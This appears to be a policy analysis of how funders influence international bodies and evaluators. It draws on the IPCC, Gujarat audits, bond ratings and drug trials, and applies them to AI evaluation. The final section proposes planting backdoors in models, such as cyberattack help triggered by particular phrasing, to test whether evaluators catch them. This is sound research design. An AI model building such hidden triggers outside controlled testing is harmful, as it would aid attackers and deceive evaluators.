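Money would be fairly easy to find for a body of that size, but its members might still not provide it. If the Panel cost $10 million a year and a donor that paid a quarter of it left, the gap would be $2.5 million. The private gift to the UNFCCC is about three times that. Yet the IPCC needed only CHF 2 million more a year to finish its reports on the planned budget, and by October 2026 its members hadn't found it, although any large economy could have paid the whole sum rather than wait for another to act.

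The Panel could probably survive losing a large funder by moving meetings online and translating less, as the IPCC's secretariat proposed. Its reports would still come out, but poorer countries would have less chance to take part in person.

Larger national programmes would be harder to save. If Britain stopped paying for UK AISI, someone else would have to pay about £60 million a year, and another government is unlikely to send that to a British ministry. It would more likely hire some of the staff for its own institute. The Report would be easier to move, since most of its authors don't work for the British government. Another country could host the secretariat and keep the same chair and experts.

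However, money can't replace access to models. When the United States leaves the IPCC, anyone can still assess published climate research, so much of what the IPCC loses is money and American help. A body that tests advanced AI could also lose access to the models, a risk that UK AISI faced in September 2026. If the United States left an international testing body, Germany and Japan could pay the American dues, but they couldn't order OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over an unreleased model.

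Political weight is just as hard to replace with money. A reporting standard that the American government supports is likely to reach the companies that matter most. If the United States left and a foundation paid its share, the staff would keep their jobs, but the standard might still lose most of its effect. This risk is smaller for the UN Panel because it doesn't need anyone to obey its findings, though governments that left would have less reason to read them. The equivalent risk for WAICO is China's departure, which could deprive it of its headquarters and perhaps most of its money.

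### Evidence that would settle the question

These cases can't separate the effect of dues from everything else that happened in 2025 and 2026. They all involve the same departing country, and the organizations vary widely in size. A better test would compare several dozen withdrawals over a few decades, by different countries and from bodies with different shares of compulsory income. For each withdrawal, researchers would need the dues owed, the cash received and when it arrived, because an organization can record dues as income in one year and still run out of cash in another. They would also need each organization's savings and a record of the work it cut.

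The hardest part is knowing what the other donors would have given anyway. Sweden might have given the IPCC more in 2017 even if the United States had stayed. It would help to compare each case with a similar organization that lost no donors, and to ask finance ministries why they gave more. Very few bodies publish donor-by-donor records as long as the IPCC's, which go back to 1989. The UN Panel could start such a record now, and include how long each donor has promised to continue and how many months of work the Panel could fund if its largest donor stopped giving.

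## Whether funders change what a body does and finds

A funder can influence a body it pays without leaving or threatening to leave. It can change the agenda, meaning which questions the body studies. A donor that pays only for cyber tests does this even if every result is accurate. A funder can also change the findings, meaning what the body concludes, as when a developer persuades an evaluator to call a dangerous model safe.

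Funders' influence over a body's agenda is easy to see from its list of projects, and it isn't always wrong, because somebody has to choose what to study. A funder that changes a body's findings is clearly doing wrong, but this is hard to detect because outsiders would need to know what an honest evaluator would have found. Research on government donors is mostly about agendas. The best research on influence over findings comes from other industries, where companies pay the people who inspect or test their products.

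### Government donors and the agenda

*Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods, 2013) examined how money had changed cooperation in global health. Donors had set up *vertical funds*, each of which fights a few specific diseases. They have narrow mandates, depend on voluntary money and justify themselves more by their results than by how they make decisions. Over the same period, donors greatly increased their earmarked funding to the WHO and the World Bank.

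Sridhar and Woods call this earmarking "Trojan multilateralism". The members govern the organization together, but the donor still decides what its money is for, so an old organization begins to work like a vertical fund. Sridhar and Woods analyse this change with principal-agent theory, which treats the members as an employer and the secretariat as an employee with its own goals. An earmarked gift works like a separate contract between one member and the secretariat.

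The political scientist Erin Graham argues that funding rules are part of how an organization is governed. When dues pay for everything, members have to agree on a budget. But if the rules allow earmarking, each donor can make its own deal with the secretariat, and the joint decision matters less, even if the charter and voting rules stay the same.

A body can use core money, which donors have not earmarked, to offset donors' priorities, but only up to the amount it has. Suppose the members of a testing body with a $20 million budget vote to split it equally between cyber tests and tests in languages other than English. If donors have earmarked $15 million for cyber tests, the secretariat can spend at most $5 million on the language tests, a quarter of the budget instead of half.

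The evidence that funders change what a body does and finds is mostly correlational. Sridhar and Woods reached mixed conclusions about the consequences, and the trends they describe coincided with other changes in global health. Donors may also earmark money for work that an organization would have done anyway. A better test would compare what members voted for with what the organization did, before and after a large donor changed its funding conditions.

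There is even less evidence that government donors change scientific findings.

### What Daugirdas's limits would do

To limit donors' influence, Kristina Daugirdas's rules for earmarked gifts, which Curl adopts, set a minimum number of donors and cap each donor's share. The minimum does little by itself, because one of a project's four donors could still give 97 percent of its money. The cap is stricter. With a 25 percent cap, for example, the UN Panel's four named donors would each have to give exactly a quarter of the Panel's gifts, though three allied governments would still provide 75 percent.

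A cap on each donor's share of funding can also cost a programme money. Suppose one donor offers $6 million and three others offer $1 million each. Under a 25 percent cap, the programme can accept only $1 million from the large donor, so its income falls from $9 million to $4 million.

The third rule, a list of acceptable restrictions, deals with the agenda most directly. It would let the secretariat refuse a gift without accusing the donor of bad motives. These rules are sensible, but the case for them rests on reasoning about incentives. There seems to be no study comparing organizations that adopted them with similar ones that didn't.

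### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on whether funders change findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But the factories still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about $480 per audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

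Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a reformed group and left the others under the usual rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
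- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When independent staff repeated the measurements, 59 percent of readings were above the limit. Auditors had put 73 percent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as meeting the standard.

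The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but didn't end them. In the reformed group, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

Nine audit firms worked in both groups at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that its reports for factories in the reformed group were 18 percentage points less likely to show that a reading met the standard. Better auditors joining the reformed group therefore can't explain the result, because the same firms reported differently under different incentives.

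The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, so the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed.

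The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because the worst polluters had the most to lose from honest reports. The regulator threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money and do no more work, and factories could go on looking for a lenient auditor if auditors were paid from a central pool but not assigned. There is some non-randomized evidence for the accuracy bonus alone, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonus began.

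The money in the pool was also raised for the study. Nobody tested a pool funded by the factories themselves, which would be the equivalent of a levy on AI developers. An individual auditor would have much the same incentives under that arrangement, since no factory could withhold the auditor's fee.

The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, using figures they call far from definitive.

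### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade companies' bonds by how likely the companies are to repay. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

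*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change, because S&P's ratings were compared with Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise reduced the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, or around $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that paying gave issuers bargaining power.

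A reasonable rival explanation is that a company may share more private information with an agency it pays, so some of the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings also tended to precede higher profits. Both explanations could be partly right, since a large issuer could share useful information and also press for a better grade.

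Changing who pays doesn't remove every conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants who assigned ratings for investors leaned towards what their clients wanted. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinize the rating. A testing institute paid by a government could similarly face pressure to go easy on that country's developers, or to find dangers that justify a bigger budget. Experts who can check its work may help limit that pressure.

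### Who sponsors drug trials

Medicine has the most research on how funding relates to findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

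Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Checking methods wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a test can follow good procedures and still favour the company that paid for it. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality and better on *blinding* (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment).

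However, these comparisons mix funders' influence over what is studied with their influence over what is found. A company may test only its most promising drugs or compare them with weak rivals. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do both. She therefore looked at trials that compared the same antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

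In Oostrom's data, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The length of the trial, the dose and the patients' characteristics didn't explain the difference. Most of it disappeared when she added unpublished trials, because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drugs did well. The published trials could therefore give a wrong overall picture even if each one was reported honestly.

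From 2005, leading medical journals accepted only trials that researchers had registered in advance, which made it harder to hide a disappointing result. The sponsorship effect shrank after that, and it was smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes about openness changed at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs reported smaller effects than other studies did. But 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 others. This difference could be due to chance. Readers should still check a sponsored evaluator's data as well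 as its summary.

Sharing the cost with another funder may reduce a sponsor's influence a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The second figure is still high, and the difference is only a correlation, because public funders may choose different kinds of trials.

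### A regulator paid by drug companies

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval of a new drug. Companies owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide most applications by set deadlines. It hired more reviewers, and decisions came much faster.

The evidence on safety is less comforting. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers facing a deadline may have finished before they had resolved their doubts. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the same year that patients gained more from getting new drugs sooner than they lost from unsafe ones. Both findings could be true, since rushing can lead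 to some bad decisions even if faster decisions help patients overall.

For AI, the danger would be the conditions attached to the fee. Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the agency first negotiates its performance targets with industry. An AI regulator in the same position might keep full control of its verdicts but agree to test each model in three weeks when it needs three months.

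### Applying the evidence to AI evaluators

None of these studies includes an AI evaluator. No published study appears to compare evaluators' findings under different payment arrangements while holding the model and access constant. The dispute over FrontierMath is a useful warning about secrecy, but one benchmark can't show how much funding usually changes results.

The Gujarat experiment has the best design, but its setting is the least similar to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. AI evaluators have more room for judgment, so two honest teams could reach different answers. A second team can also re-check a result only if the developer keeps the same version of the model available.

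The law also helped Gujarat's auditors get into factories, because a factory that failed to file an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten factories in the study filed no report in a given year, and the results suggest that especially dirty ones were more likely not to file. If factories avoided a legal duty despite such severe penalties, the AI developers with the most to hide could easily avoid a voluntary scheme.

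Bond rating is closer in one respect, because a few agencies deal repeatedly with customers they want to keep. It also suggests that complete separation has a drawback, since an evaluator who works closely with a developer may learn things that an outsider wouldn't, as the six METR researchers at Anthropic presumably hope to do. A good arrangement would keep that flow of information but remove the developer's power to reward or punish the evaluator.

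The drug trials suggest that who controls publication, which was argued over in the autumn, matters at least as much as who pays the fee. If a developer commissions ten honest evaluations, seven reassuring and three alarming, and allows only the reassuring ones to be published, readers will think the model is much safer than it is, even though no evaluator wrote anything false.

### Safeguards in order of evidence

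The table ranks safeguards by the strength of the evidence for them. A safeguard near the bottom may still be worth having if it is cheap.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An outside office assigns evaluators, pays them a fixed fee and has a sample of their results re-checked | Randomized experiment (Duflo and colleagues) | One industry; parts not tested separately |
| Evaluators register their tests in advance and publish all results | Same drugs under different sponsors (Oostrom) | Other openness rules changed too |
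| Evaluators have no large fees or other business at stake with the developer | Same bonds before and after a change of payer (Jiang and colleagues) | Issuer-paid ratings may also have become more accurate |
| Several funders share the cost, with a cap on each share | Correlation in drug trials; Daugirdas's reasoning | Jointly funded work may differ in other ways |
| Evaluators disclose their funders | Lets readers discount sponsored findings | Doesn't remove the bias |
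| Certification and rotation, while the developer still chooses and pays | Gujarat's old system had both and still produced many false reports | They might work better with real checks |

Disclosure ranks low because it hasn't stopped clinical trials from tending to favour their sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes that most trial reports already name their funders. Still, researchers couldn't have measured the tendency to favour sponsors without disclosure.

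The top safeguard would need changes for AI. An evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting a new relationship is costly. A fixed term of two or three years would suit an embedded team, as long as the developer couldn't end it early. The fee would also have to cover the real cost of the work, or evaluators would have a reason to skip the hardest tests.

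None of the studies tests guaranteed access, so it isn't in the table. It is probably a condition for all the other safeguards.

These safeguards mostly protect findings. To protect its agenda, an AI body needs Daugirdas's list of acceptable restrictions and enough core money to pay for tests that no donor wants. It could also publish a list of the projects it proposed but couldn't fund. If nobody paid for tests in African languages, for instance, the gap would at least be public.

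### An experiment on AI evaluators

A direct test would give evaluators models with flaws the organizers had planted. They could train one copy of a model to help with a certain kind of cyberattack when a user phrases the request in a particular way, and leave another copy unchanged. The organizers would then know the right answer, which outsiders rarely do in a real evaluation. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

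The experiment should separate who chooses the evaluator from who pays. It would need four groups:

- the developer chooses and pays
- the developer chooses, but a pool pays
- an outside office chooses, but the developer pays
- an outside office chooses and a pool pays

All four groups should get the same fee, computing power and access to the models. The organizers would assign evaluations to the groups at random and record how many planted flaws each evaluator missed or played down. They would also need to record what evaluators wrote before the developer saw a draft, to find out whether the pressure affected the testing or the published report.

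If changing the payer reduced false reassurance as much as the whole Gujarat reform did, from 29 percent to 6 percent, standard methods would need about 40 evaluations paid for by developers and 40 paid for by the pool to detect the effect reliably. An effect half that size would require about 210 of each. The real numbers would be higher because evaluations by the same firm aren't independent. The six companies that signed the White House accord could supply 48 evaluations a year if each submitted two models for tests in four areas. At that rate, detecting the larger effect would take about two years and the smaller one almost nine.

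Researchers could get a faster answer by planting flaws in open models, which they can use without a developer's permission. But the evaluators would have no future business to lose, and the bond study suggests that much of the pressure comes from the prospect of losing it. The experiment would be most informative if real developers took part and the evaluators knew that those developers would be hiring again next year.
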